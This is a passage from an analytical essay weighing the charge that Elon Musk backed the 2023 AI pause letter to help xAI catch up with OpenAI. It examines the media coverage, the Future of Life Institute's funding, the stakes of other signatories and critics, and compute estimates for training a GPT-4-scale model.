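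That fits a lasting concern, and it doesn't strictly contradict what he said in July, because Amodei wanted to slow AI down, not stop it. But it raises the same doubt as his 2023 signature. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, says the three words "cost Elon Musk nothing", and it's hard to disagree, since Altman had at least made a promise that outsiders could check.

It isn't clear whether a slowdown would have served Musk's interests this time. In August he had renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times story relayed by IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). If he thought he was losing, a slowdown would have helped him. But by then SpaceX was renting computing power to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month, according to the same report, and a real slowdown might have reduced its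 best customer's demand.

After the midterm elections in November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Rediff's *Brave new world* (2026) reports that Musk replied, "It's a Brave New World", a comment that neither supports nor opposes a pause. A one-line post is weak evidence, but in 2023 Musk had said that he signed the letter to put his support for a pause on record, and here he passed up an easy chance to repeat it.

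## How the charge was used against the letter as a whole

Musk's motives are directly relevant to only one of the pause letter's thousands of signatures. To use them against the letter as a whole, a critic has to connect them to the people who wrote it, or at least to how the public saw it. In the spring of 2023, journalists and critics did this by describing the letter as Musk's and pointing out that his foundation had given money to FLI.

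### "Elon Musk's AI letter"

Many of the first headlines led with Musk, including *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) and ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023). Of these three, only Kahn's named another signatory.

Two days later, the letter was being presented as Musk's own. The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) opens accurately with "a letter signed by Elon Musk and hundreds of experts", but its headline attributes the letter to him alone. The title of Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* is vaguer, since "Musk-backed" could mean that he signed the letter or paid for it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*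 uses the clumsier but accurate "Musk-signed".

FLI's own list didn't suggest any of this. e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) reproduces part of the list as it stood on 29 March, with Bengio and Russell above Musk. Mila announced the letter under Bengio's name. Editors presumably picked Musk because far more of their readers had heard of him. FLI must have known his name would draw attention too.

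People who saw the letter as Musk's were likely to ask what he wanted from it, and early coverage suggested an answer. In a 29 March story carried by Carrier Management (2023), Bloomberg wrote that the letter highlighted "ongoing tensions between Musk and OpenAI". The story described his departure from the board and his later attacks on the company, mentioned that he was looking into a rival laboratory, and identified his foundation as FLI's biggest contributor. Bloomberg didn't accuse him of anything, but readers could infer the charge from these details. The story also included some evidence against the charge. In a podcast shortly before, Altman had called Musk a "jerk" but said he believed Musk was very stressed about humanity's future.

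Six months later, Albergotti (2023) interviewed FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, and still introduced the letter as a call by Musk, Wozniak and "other tech luminaries".

### FLI's money

The money matters more than the headlines because it suggests how Musk could have influenced a letter he didn't write. Forbes' idea that he had "laundered" his worries about OpenAI through a charity depends on that money.

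Musk was an early backer of FLI. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced his gift in January 2015, when FLI was less than a year old, and said it would fund research worldwide on keeping AI beneficial. Like Musk's first warnings about AI, that gift came before OpenAI existed. A later gift looks more suspicious because Musk had broken with OpenAI by then, though ChatGPT was still about a year away. PC Gamer reports that the Musk Foundation gave FLI €3,531,696 (about $4.2 million) in 2021 and was its largest listed donor. Teslarati reports a $4 million gift in 2022, which may be a separate donation or the same one listed under a different year, and adds that Musk was an adviser to FLI.

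Reuters made the link between Musk and FLI sound much stronger than that. In the agency's first report, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*, Narayan, Hu and colleagues wrote that FLI was "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation", along with the London group Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. They cited the European Union's transparency register, where organisations that lobby the EU declare their funding. Blaze Media's *Elon Musk, tech experts urge AI labs to pump the brakes* repeated the claim in a sentence that left out the other two donors.

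Reuters used the phrase "primarily funded" again on 31 March, as Gulf News' copy of the story, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, shows. Reuters then corrected the story. The version on its own site calls the Musk Foundation "a major donor" and carries a notice that the foundation is "a major, not the primary donor". The notice covers only the 31 March story, and in April 2026 an Indian news site still had the earlier report by Narayan and colleagues with "primarily funded" in it.

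The correction was right, and even "a major donor" may overstate Musk's share of FLI's funding in 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts FLI's revenue at $482,479 in 2020 and $549.5 million in 2021. Musk's gift was therefore almost nine times FLI's 2020 revenue but less than 1% of its 2021 revenue.

Nearly all the rest came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes his 2021 gift as unconditional, says that part of it serves as an endowment, and calls him "our largest donor by far". Press reports valued the gift, made in cryptocurrency, at about $665 million, which is the source of the $665.8 million often given as the institute's 2021 endowment. The real endowment was probably smaller, since InfluenceWatch lists total assets of only $537.1 million for that year. The gap may just reflect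 when the coins were valued, because cryptocurrency prices change quickly.

This also explains why PC Gamer called Musk the "largest listed donor". Buterin's gift was more than a hundred times the size of Musk's, so it evidently wasn't on the list. Reuters mistook an incomplete list of FLI's funding for a complete one, and Bloomberg's description of Musk as the "biggest contributor" is also wrong if FLI's own account is correct.

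In March 2023 FLI had no financial need to please Musk. It had spent about $16 million in 2021, and at that rate its assets would have lasted for decades. The suspicion could still be right, because an organisation can listen to an old patron whose money it no longer needs, particularly one who advises it. FLI says that only one donor, its board member Jaan Tallinn, has any say in its positions, and that it refuses money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, among them "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI". As worded, that rule would still let the Musk Foundation give again, because it isn't a company. FLI's statements about its donors also come from well after the letter. An FLI page with figures for 2024 already said that no donor except Tallinn had a say, but neither that page nor the later statement records who spoke to whom in March 2023.

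More recent filings suggest that Musk's money is no longer important to FLI. According to the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026), nearly all of the roughly €38.5 million FLI received in donations in 2025 came from the Lightcone Foundation.

### What FLI and the letter's supporters answered

Two days after the letter made the news, Tegmark told Reuters that it was "quite hilarious" to see people claim that Musk was trying to slow down the competition. He said that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter, and added, "This is not about one company." In FAQs posted the same day, the Future of Life Institute wrote that six months was too short for others to catch up, but it was answering a question about rival countries, not about Musk.

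The claim about drafting matters most in this reply, because if Musk had no part in writing the letter, his motives can't have shaped what FLI asked for. Tegmark could also speak with authority about FLI's purpose, but not about Musk's, and the two need not match. FLI may have wanted a pause for everyone's safety while Musk signed for his own reasons, in which case both Tegmark and Musk's critics told the truth.

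Other supporters mostly talked about AI. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University who signed, told Narayan and colleagues that the letter wasn't perfect but that "the spirit is right", and that the big companies' growing secrecy made it hard for society to defend itself. Readers can judge that argument without having a view on Musk. Dan Hendrycks, whose work FLI had cited, stood by the letter's contents and told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. He later became an adviser to xAI, which slightly weakens his support as evidence that the letter was independent of Musk, but he had been publishing on the subject before xAI existed.

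Musk's comment on the letter was resigned: "Leading AGI developers will not heed this warning, but at least it was said." The future tense suggests that he wrote this before the labs had responded. If so, he predicted that the letter would fail, which adds credibility to his later claim that he had thought the pause futile.

OpenAI had the most to gain from the charge but didn't use it in its first public response. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told Bloomberg that Altman had not signed the letter, although his name had briefly appeared on the list, and that the company had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety after training it, Carrier Management reported. The second point addressed the letter's substance by implying that OpenAI already did what FLI wanted labs to do, though FLI had asked for outside experts to check the work.

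### Arguments and testimony

Logicians call this kind of objection a circumstantial ad hominem because it points to the interests or situation of the person making an argument instead of addressing the argument. It is often a mistake. A roofer who tells you that your roof leaks will earn money if you believe him, but if he takes you up a ladder and shows you the hole, his interest in the repair is irrelevant. If you have only his word, his interest is a good reason to ask a second roofer, but not to conclude that the roof is sound.

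FLI gave its readers some of both. Its argument in the pause letter goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems are starting to compete with people at general tasks, and more powerful ones could do profound harm.
2. Building such systems therefore calls for careful planning.
3. The labs are racing one another instead, and can't understand, predict or reliably control what they build.
4. So they should stop training more powerful systems until they have agreed on safety rules that outsiders can check.

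Musk's business has no bearing on whether any of these steps is true. The Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now." A reader could look up the statement and judge whether the reply was fair without trusting the institute.

The better criticisms of the letter addressed the steps it proposed. Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University, saw no need to "pull the handbrake" and wanted stricter transparency rules instead. The Center for Data Innovation, which has funding from Google and other technology companies, warned in the article carried by ITIF that a US pause would let China gain an advantage. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, a co-author of one of the papers that FLI cited, objected that it was unclear what counted as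 more powerful than GPT-4. The strength of these objections doesn't depend on whether Musk signed the letter or whether he did so for profit.

Some critics mixed the two kinds of objection. Mitchell also said that FLI was promoting "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", a broader claim about interests than the charge against Musk. She and her co-authors developed it in a joint response, which PC Gamer summarizes. They refused to adjust to "the priorities of a few privileged individuals" and argued that the profit motive was driving the race. But most of their response concerned the harms that AI was already doing and the rules that might reduce them, which readers can assess without deciding who FLI's supporters are or what they want.

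Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI had also cited, called it "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a warning about machine-made propaganda, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. She also had a personal grievance, because Twitter's new charges for data were hurting her lab's research. Her remark was about Musk and didn't address whether AI will flood the internet with propaganda. Her serious objection to the letter was that AI could make the gravest risks worse without reaching human-level intelligence.

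Motives matter for claims that ordinary readers could not check. Hardly anyone outside the field could judge whether the labs understood their own systems, and FLI asked people to take this partly on trust by citing research and listing well-known signatories. An open letter with thousands of signatures is testimony as well as an argument, so it is reasonable to ask what the signatories stand to gain.

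A signature is evidence that a pause is needed only to the extent that the signer is more likely to sign if it is needed than if it isn't. If, to use invented numbers, an honest expert has a 30% chance of signing in the first case and a 10% chance in the second, his signature should triple a reader's odds that a pause is needed. The signature of an opportunist who would sign in either case shouldn't change those odds. Even proof of a commercial motive could therefore at most make Musk's signature worthless as evidence, without making it evidence against a pause.

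Suspicion can also legitimately prompt readers to check whom a proposal's terms favour. The GPT-4 ceiling, for instance, favoured newcomers whatever Musk's motives were, and someone who thinks the ceiling unfair can object to it directly.

### The letter without Musk

Without Musk, the letter still has 31,809 of the 31,810 names FLI has counted, but that number is less impressive than it sounds. Anthony Aguirre, speaking for FLI, told Bloomberg that verifying the whole list "exceeds our capacity". False names on the early list included Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, according to a Vice report cited by PC Gamer. Even the genuine names are not thousands of separate assessments of the danger, because most people who sign an open letter have read the same few articles and noticed who signed before them, and some of this letter's signatories may have signed because Musk did.

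Any weight the list of signatories has as testimony comes mostly from the specialists near the top, and removing Musk would hardly change it. Bengio and Russell had spent their careers on AI and had advised on the text. Musk mainly contributed publicity. He had some inside knowledge from funding and running companies that use AI, but nobody needed his word on whether researchers could predict what a large model would do.

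Criticism did more damage to the letter's citations than to its list of signatories. Reuters counted twelve pieces of research cited for the opening claim that AI poses profound risks, and reported that four experts had expressed concern about FLI's use of their work. Tegmark answered that a citation meant only that FLI took the authors to endorse the sentence in question, not the whole letter, which is how citations normally work. But Dori-Hacohen complained that her research concerned present-day AI while FLI was asking for a halt to future systems, so readers who took the footnote as a sign that she supported the pause were mistaken. Two of the other works are books, one by Tegmark, who ran the organisation that wrote the letter, and one by Russell, who advised on it. That footnote gives better grounds for questioning how much of the field supported FLI than anything in Musk's company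 filings.

If Musk had shaped the text, removing his name would not remove his influence from the choice of threshold, the length of the pause or the timing, and a reader would have to treat the whole proposal as possibly his. The defence therefore depends heavily on FLI's account of the drafting. Musk's funding of FLI and his advisory role there are reasons to check that account, but they aren't evidence that it is false. To show that Musk's motive shaped the letter, a critic would need evidence such as a draft with his changes or a message in which he asked FLI to act, and the early accusations contained neither.

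### Whether the charge hurt the letter

The evidence is mixed on whether Musk's involvement discredited the call for a pause. People often assume it did, but this is hard to test.

People kept signing the letter as the charge spread. It had more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March, when Tegmark was already answering questions about Musk, and about 27,000 by 5 May, three weeks after the press discovered X.AI Corp. Comparatively few people have signed since, but open letters usually lose momentum once they leave the news. The count also excludes anyone who read about Musk and decided not to sign.

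No lab paused, but the reasons the industry gave in those first days did not depend on Musk's involvement. Pichai spoke of a collective action problem, and OpenAI pointed to its own safety work. Executives might have had the charge in mind and left it out to be polite. But they also had obvious commercial reasons to continue, whoever had signed, so the letter would probably have failed even under Bengio's name alone.

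The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reports that Tegmark considered the letter a success although no pause had followed. He was not a neutral judge, but if he is right, Musk's fame may deserve some of the credit. Musk's name gave sceptics a reason to dismiss the letter, but it also brought the letter to millions of people who would never have opened an announcement from a research institute in Quebec.

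To separate these effects, a researcher could show the letter to two similar groups of readers, with Musk's name on only one group's copy, and then tell some of them about X.AI Corp. Comparing press coverage from before and after 14 April 2023 would be a rougher guide. Without such a comparison, the claims that the charge made the letter fail, weakened it much, or did it no harm are all assertions.

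OpenAI's critics have since faced questions about their ties to Musk. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, as part of its legal battle with Musk. The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and a form of intimidation.

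## Other signatories and critics with a stake in AI companies

Musk wasn't the only signatory with an AI business, and several opponents of the pause had one too. If a stake in the outcome were enough to make a position insincere, it would discredit all of them. Their cases therefore help test the charge against Musk.

### Emad Mostaque

Mostaque founded and ran Stability AI, whose image generator, Stable Diffusion, competed with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The pause would hardly have affected that rivalry, because image generators take far less computation to train than GPT-4 did, so OpenAI could have kept improving its own. Stability stood to gain in language models, a market it was about to enter and in which OpenAI was far ahead.

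Mostaque wrote on Twitter that he didn't agree with everything in the letter, Semafor reported. But he thought the speed of the race was "not safe for something the creators consider as potentially an existential risk", and he wanted the labs to "take a breath, coordinate and carry on". His comment about speed relies on what other developers believed about the danger, and his own fears seem to have been milder. Fortune's *AI controls humanity in worst case scenario* (2023) quotes him guessing in May that a superior AI would find people "a bit boring" and leave, though he added that he could be wrong.

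On 19 April, three weeks after the letter made the news, Stability released the first of its StableLM language models. They had 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, had 175 billion. Stability's models were therefore far below the letter's limit, and releasing them didn't breach its terms.

Emad Mostaque resigned as Stability AI's CEO in March 2024. *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that he left after investors revolted and many staff quit. VentureBeat's *Stability AI founder and CEO Emad Mostaque resigns* quotes his parting statement that it was "now time to ensure AI remains open and decentralised". Either that conviction or his company's struggles might well have led him to want the biggest labs to stop pulling ahead.

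### Connor Leahy

Leahy was chief executive of Conjecture, a start-up he co-founded in March 2022 to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a group that set out in 2020 to replicate GPT-3 and released some of the first large language models that anyone could download. A critic could call him hypocritical for wanting to slow down a technology he had helped to spread.

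The catch-up story doesn't fit him well, though. Conjecture did train language models, but it planned to combine weaker ones into systems whose behaviour would be easier to predict. The pause would not have restricted that work. It might have helped Conjecture a little, because combining weaker models looks more attractive when nobody is releasing stronger ones, and public alarm about AI can help a company that works on safety.

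Leahy spoke bluntly about the danger, telling an interviewer "We are super, super fucked" in an article published the day the letter made the news. He later sought more than the pause proposed in the letter. By October 2023 he was working with ControlAI, a campaign group, to persuade governments to pause the development of AGI. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. It isn't clear that Conjecture was a healthy business, so he may not have sacrificed much. But the company's small gain from a pause is a poor explanation for three years of campaigning.

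### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), deserves the closest look because he influenced what FLI asked for. He described the drafting in an April 2023 podcast episode, FLI's *Special*. He said people at FLI thought of trying a letter around the time of a call on 21 March. If he remembered the date correctly, X.AI Corp. was already twelve days old by then, so Musk can hardly have set up the company to take advantage of this particular letter.

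Tallinn also said that the drafters put the six-month figure into some versions of the letter and took it out of others. They kept it partly because they thought it better that the labs refuse a modest request, if they were going to refuse at all. Labs that turned down an indefinite pause could claim that they would have accepted six months.

Jaan Tallinn had a larger financial interest than Mostaque or Leahy. He had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups and had led Anthropic's first big funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He was also an observer on Anthropic's board. He had invested in Leahy's company, Conjecture, so their signatures weren't entirely independent.

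Tallinn said in the podcast that he invested in AI laboratories to have a voice in them, and tried to keep his stakes small enough not to speed them up. Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* reports that he asked Dario Amodei to seek offers from venture capital funds before taking his money. He wanted his money to replace another investor's without increasing the total invested. This is Tallinn's own explanation of a very profitable investment, but it is specific, and Anthropic's founders were in a position to contradict it.

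The pause would have applied directly to Anthropic, which Tallinn put in the first tier of labs running the most dangerous experiments, with OpenAI and DeepMind. His interviewer asked him about press reports of a leaked Anthropic fundraising document. The company reportedly wanted about $5 billion, planned a model that would cost $1 billion to train, and thought that labs which fell behind in 2025 and 2026 might never catch up. Tallinn wouldn't confirm the reports, but said that if they were accurate, they were strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed", an unusual comment from an investor in a company that is trying to raise money.

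Even so, a determined critic could argue that Tallinn had a financial interest in a pause. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was weaker than GPT-4 in March 2023, so the company could have used six months to catch up with OpenAI, though it would have struggled to raise billions for a model it wasn't allowed to train. Tallinn also had stakes in dozens of companies that built products with AI. He told his interviewer that each new generation of language models could wipe out six months or a year of such a company's work, and a pause would have protected those companies.

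The charge would be weak in his case, because he also wanted a limit that could have bound Anthropic for much longer than six months. He called for governments to cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. He said his plan to steer the labs by investing in them had failed, and he told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded hadn't signed the letter. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

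Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, citing Forbes, puts Tallinn's stake at an estimated 1.15%, worth $15.6 billion at the offer price, or about 260 times the $60 million he paid. His exact holding isn't public, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. The shares briefly fell below the offer price the following week, and he can't sell yet. The fortune makes it easy to accuse him of self-interest, but he has it because the pause he asked for didn't happen.

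### Researchers at xAI and DeepMind

When Musk announced xAI in July 2023, he named eleven colleagues, including Igor Babuschkin. Accounts of the letter do not usually name any of the eleven as signatories, though one of them may be among the more than 30,000 people who signed. A signature from Babuschkin would be the most interesting, because Musk was already recruiting him in February. Some of the others still worked for other companies in March, so their signatures would be weak evidence about xAI.

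Three DeepMind researchers signed the letter, according to The Decoder. DeepMind, then a sister company of Google under Alphabet, was one of the few labs that could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, so the pause would have stopped their own employer from doing so. DeepMind and Google both trailed OpenAI, and the researchers may have thought a delay would help them catch up. But Google's chief executive, who also ran Alphabet, would not commit to a pause, so he evidently didn't expect it to benefit the companies.

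### Hoffman, LeCun and Altman

Reid Hoffman, who accused Musk of wanting others to slow down so that he could speed up, had ties to three competing AI companies. His charitable foundation was among the first investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019, and he sat on OpenAI's board until 3 March 2023, less than four weeks before the letter came out. He said he left to avoid conflicts with his venture capital firm's AI investments. He stayed on the board of Microsoft, which had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January.

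Hoffman had also co-founded an AI laboratory, Inflection, in 2022. It released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023, the same month he renewed his criticism of Musk. A pause would have hurt OpenAI and Microsoft, but Inflection was a newcomer and might have gained from it in the same way as xAI. On balance, his opposition to the pause suited his investments, though his argument about safety doesn't depend on them.

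Yann LeCun, who had worked for Meta since 2013, when it was still Facebook, opposed the letter from the start and said he disagreed with its premise. Yet a pause might have suited Meta by giving it six months to catch up. The LLaMA language models it released to researchers in February 2023 did not match GPT-4, and neither did the successors it published in July.

Meta had other reasons to dislike the letter. FLI wanted audits, liability and tracking of powerful systems, which would have been awkward for a company starting to give its models away, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. By May 2024, when LeCun mocked Musk's recruitment post, he also had a more immediate interest, because Meta and xAI were hiring from the same small pool of researchers. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company.

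Sam Altman had the most obvious reason to oppose the pause, since FLI's letter proposed halting the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, his company's newest model. He told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, but as its chief executive he still had plenty at stake. In April he had complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time.

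If so, the pause would have hurt OpenAI less, at least at first, than the pause's critics and supporters assumed. That makes it less likely that Altman refused only to protect a training run. It also makes his refusal harder to excuse, because he could have publicly promised to do what he said he was already doing. In May he did sign a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it didn't commit OpenAI to anything.

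Some opponents of the letter had less to lose from a pause. Kahn quotes Andrew Ng, whose company Landing AI helps businesses use image-recognition software, calling the moratorium "a terrible idea" and a pause imposed by governments "anti-competitive". Landing AI was not about to train a model more powerful than GPT-4. Ng may have wanted better models to build on, but that interest is at most indirect.

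### How well interests predict positions

| Person | Main AI interest in March 2023 | Position on the pause | Likely effect of a pause on that interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | X.AI Corp., new and unannounced | For | Helpful |
| Mostaque | Ran Stability AI | For | Helpful in language models |
| Leahy | Ran Conjecture | For | Slightly helpful |
| Tallinn | Investor in Anthropic and many others | For | Mixed, probably harmful to Anthropic |
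| Hoffman | OpenAI, Microsoft, Inflection | Against | Harmful overall, possibly helpful to Inflection |
| LeCun | Worked for Meta | Against | Mixed |
| Altman | Ran OpenAI | Against | Harmful, perhaps not at first |

The table gives the charge some support. The three signatories who ran AI companies were all well below the ceiling and free to keep building, while the head of the leading lab declined to sign. But Tallinn and LeCun fit the pattern poorly, and so do Anthropic and Google, which were behind OpenAI and didn't sign either. Seven people are too few to establish a pattern, especially since they were chosen for being famous or controversial.

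The last column can also be used to support opposite conclusions. A company that trails its rivals can use a pause to catch up, and one that leads can use it to keep newcomers out. If either opposes the pause, a critic can point to the profits it would lose. In 2023 people mostly suspected the companies that were behind, although the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Kahn's readers that the letter would probably benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate.

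In June 2026 the suspicion shifted to Anthropic, by then one of the strongest labs, when it raised the idea of a pause itself. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) treats this as a return to the 2023 letter with better arguments. A commentary from the National University of Singapore observed that those best placed to call for a pause also had the greatest financial and strategic stakes in continuing development. It argued that people should examine Anthropic's proposal with those stakes in mind, but not that the stakes disqualified Anthropic.

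A stake in an AI company is therefore poor evidence of insincerity in this debate, because almost everyone who knew enough to be worth hearing had one. Acting against that stake is stronger evidence of sincerity. Tallinn asked for limits on a company he partly owned, and the DeepMind researchers asked their own employer to stop. We don't have that kind of evidence for Musk, but we also don't have it for Mostaque and Leahy, who signed, or for Hoffman and Altman, who refused.

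Musk differs from the others on disclosure. His company came to light about two weeks after the letter was published, whereas readers could take the other men's interests into account from the first day. Kahn's first report on the letter named Mostaque's and Leahy's companies. It introduced Tallinn only as a co-founder of Skype and FLI, and quoted Anthropic without mentioning his connection to it, but his investment in Anthropic had been public since 2021. Hoffman had already announced his departure from OpenAI's board.

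## Whether a six-month pause would have helped xAI catch up

The charge that Musk wanted to catch up assumes that six months would have helped a company that had only just come into existence. Silicon Republic reported that in mid-April 2023 he was still courting investors from SpaceX and Tesla. Critics have rarely checked whether xAI could have used a pause at that stage. Its computing needs and what it and its rivals did later give a fair idea of whether it could.

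### How a ceiling favours a newcomer

FLI's limit would have let a newcomer build up to the level of GPT-4 while the labs already there waited. But whatever xAI could build by the end of September 2023, it could have built without a pause. The pause would have helped xAI only by holding back OpenAI and Google, so xAI could have gained roughly six months at most, unless the labs extended the pause. An extension was possible, since FLI had asked for "at least" six months. Testifying to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, Altman asked whether the labs would pause for another six months after the first six (Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*).

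The real gain would probably have been smaller, because a paused lab can still prepare. OpenAI could have planned its next model, run smaller experiments and started the big training run the day the pause ended. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. If 2023 was similar, much of OpenAI's work could have continued without breaking the pause.

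A pause might also have helped xAI indirectly, by making bored researchers easier to hire or chips easier to buy. The effect on chips would probably have been slight, because OpenAI would have had other work for any that the pause freed up. Altman told the senators that the company was so short of GPUs that "the less people use our products, the better".

The ceiling itself shouldn't be read as a favour to Musk, because almost any rule aimed at the most powerful systems will suit companies that don't have one yet. At the same hearing Altman, who had the most to lose from such a rule, argued that regulation should be strictest for OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and shouldn't slow down start-ups. He suggested a threshold of computation as the easiest line to draw, although he preferred one based on what a model can do. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, warned against rules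 so burdensome that only big companies could comply.

### How long it would take to train a GPT-4

The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on what is known about its hardware and the length of the run. OpenAI has not published the figure.

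Suppose that xAI had the use of all the roughly 10,000 GPUs that Musk had reportedly bought. Chips never run at full speed in a large cluster, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose also that they averaged 40% of their peak. The training time in seconds is then

total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × 0.4).

The answer depends heavily on the type of chip. Nvidia's A100 was the older one in 2023, and the H100 was its successor.

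| | 10,000 A100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one chip, operations per second | 312 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Speed of the cluster at 40% of peak | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ | 3.96 × 10¹⁸ |
| Time to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations | About 185 days | About 59 days |

The run would have taken the whole pause on A100s, but only about two months on H100s, leaving about four months for everything else. If the chips had averaged only 30% of their peak performance, it would have taken about 247 days on A100s or 78 days on H100s. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4.

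The slower estimate may be nearer the truth for this purchase. The reported price of tens of millions of dollars was less than $10,000 per chip, which would have been unusually low for H100s. But Musk could also use other chips. TechCrunch reports that in September 2023 Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison said xAI had signed a contract to train its models on Oracle's cloud. TechCrunch suggests that Oracle may have supplied the GPUs for Grok, in which case the 10,000 chips may have played little part in training the model.

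Both estimates cover only the final training run, which could start only once the chips were delivered, installed and connected and the engineers knew exactly what to train. Neither condition was met in April 2023. *Musk's xAI exit shows Anthropic's AI strength* (Liang, 2026) recounts that xAI built its first big cluster, Colossus, in 122 days in 2024, a job that Nvidia's chief executive said would normally take four years. This is probably the fastest such build on record. Adding 59 days of training on H100s gives 181 days, almost exactly six months. A smaller cluster in one of Twitter's existing data centres might have gone up faster, but xAI had billions of dollars to spend by the time it built Colossus.

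xAI also needed people and training data. OpenAI credited 284 contributors to GPT-4, whereas Musk launched xAI in July with eleven colleagues. They had to collect and clean the training text and write the software that keeps thousands of chips working in sync. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) compares a training run to a freight train that derails if a single car comes off the tracks. It lists manufacturing defects, loose connections and failing memory among the causes of failure, and says these become frequent on large clusters. A newcomer should expect to lose some time to failed runs, and to spend more on experiments that show which run is worth attempting.

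xAI didn't need as many operations as OpenAI, since methods improve and later developers can often get the same results with less computation, but this probably wasn't enough to close the gap in six months. Inflection, Reid Hoffman's start-up, was about a year older than xAI, yet its Inflection-2 model, announced in the same month as Grok, used 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, or about half of GPT-4's total. Even a well-funded newcomer with a year's head start was therefore still some way below the ceiling when the pause would have been over.

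### What OpenAI would have lost

xAI's gain also depends on what OpenAI would have done with the six months. When Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5, he was speaking at an MIT event and correcting an earlier version of the pause letter, which he said had claimed that it was, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reports. In May he told the Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had no plans to start within the next six months, which takes us to mid-November, well past the end of the proposed pause. In June he said the company was "nowhere close", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

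If we take Altman at his word, OpenAI would have lost hardly any training time to a pause. That also fits the plans he described that spring. He thought the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023)). He also said at MIT that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4", which The Decoder took to mean plugins that connect the model to the internet and other software. Most of that work could have continued during a pause on larger training runs.

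Altman had an obvious interest in easing concerns, and OpenAI could have been training something more powerful than GPT-4 under a name other than "GPT-5". The models it released give no sign of this. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, practically the same as the original GPT-4, and that training GPT-4o, released in May 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵. But Epoch derives some of its estimates from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the difference may not be real. OpenAI could also have done a large training run that it abandoned or kept private.

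Google would probably have lost more. According to the same list, its Gemini 1.0 Ultra used about 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4. In May, The Decoder expected the Gemini project to produce Google's most powerful system later that year, so Google would have needed to do at least part of the training during the pause FLI wanted.

Google was OpenAI's strongest competitor. A pause that delayed Gemini while OpenAI kept selling and improving GPT-4 could have helped OpenAI stay ahead for longer, which complicates the charge as critics usually put it. xAI would have gained some ground on Google, but OpenAI was the company Musk resented.

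### What xAI had after seven months

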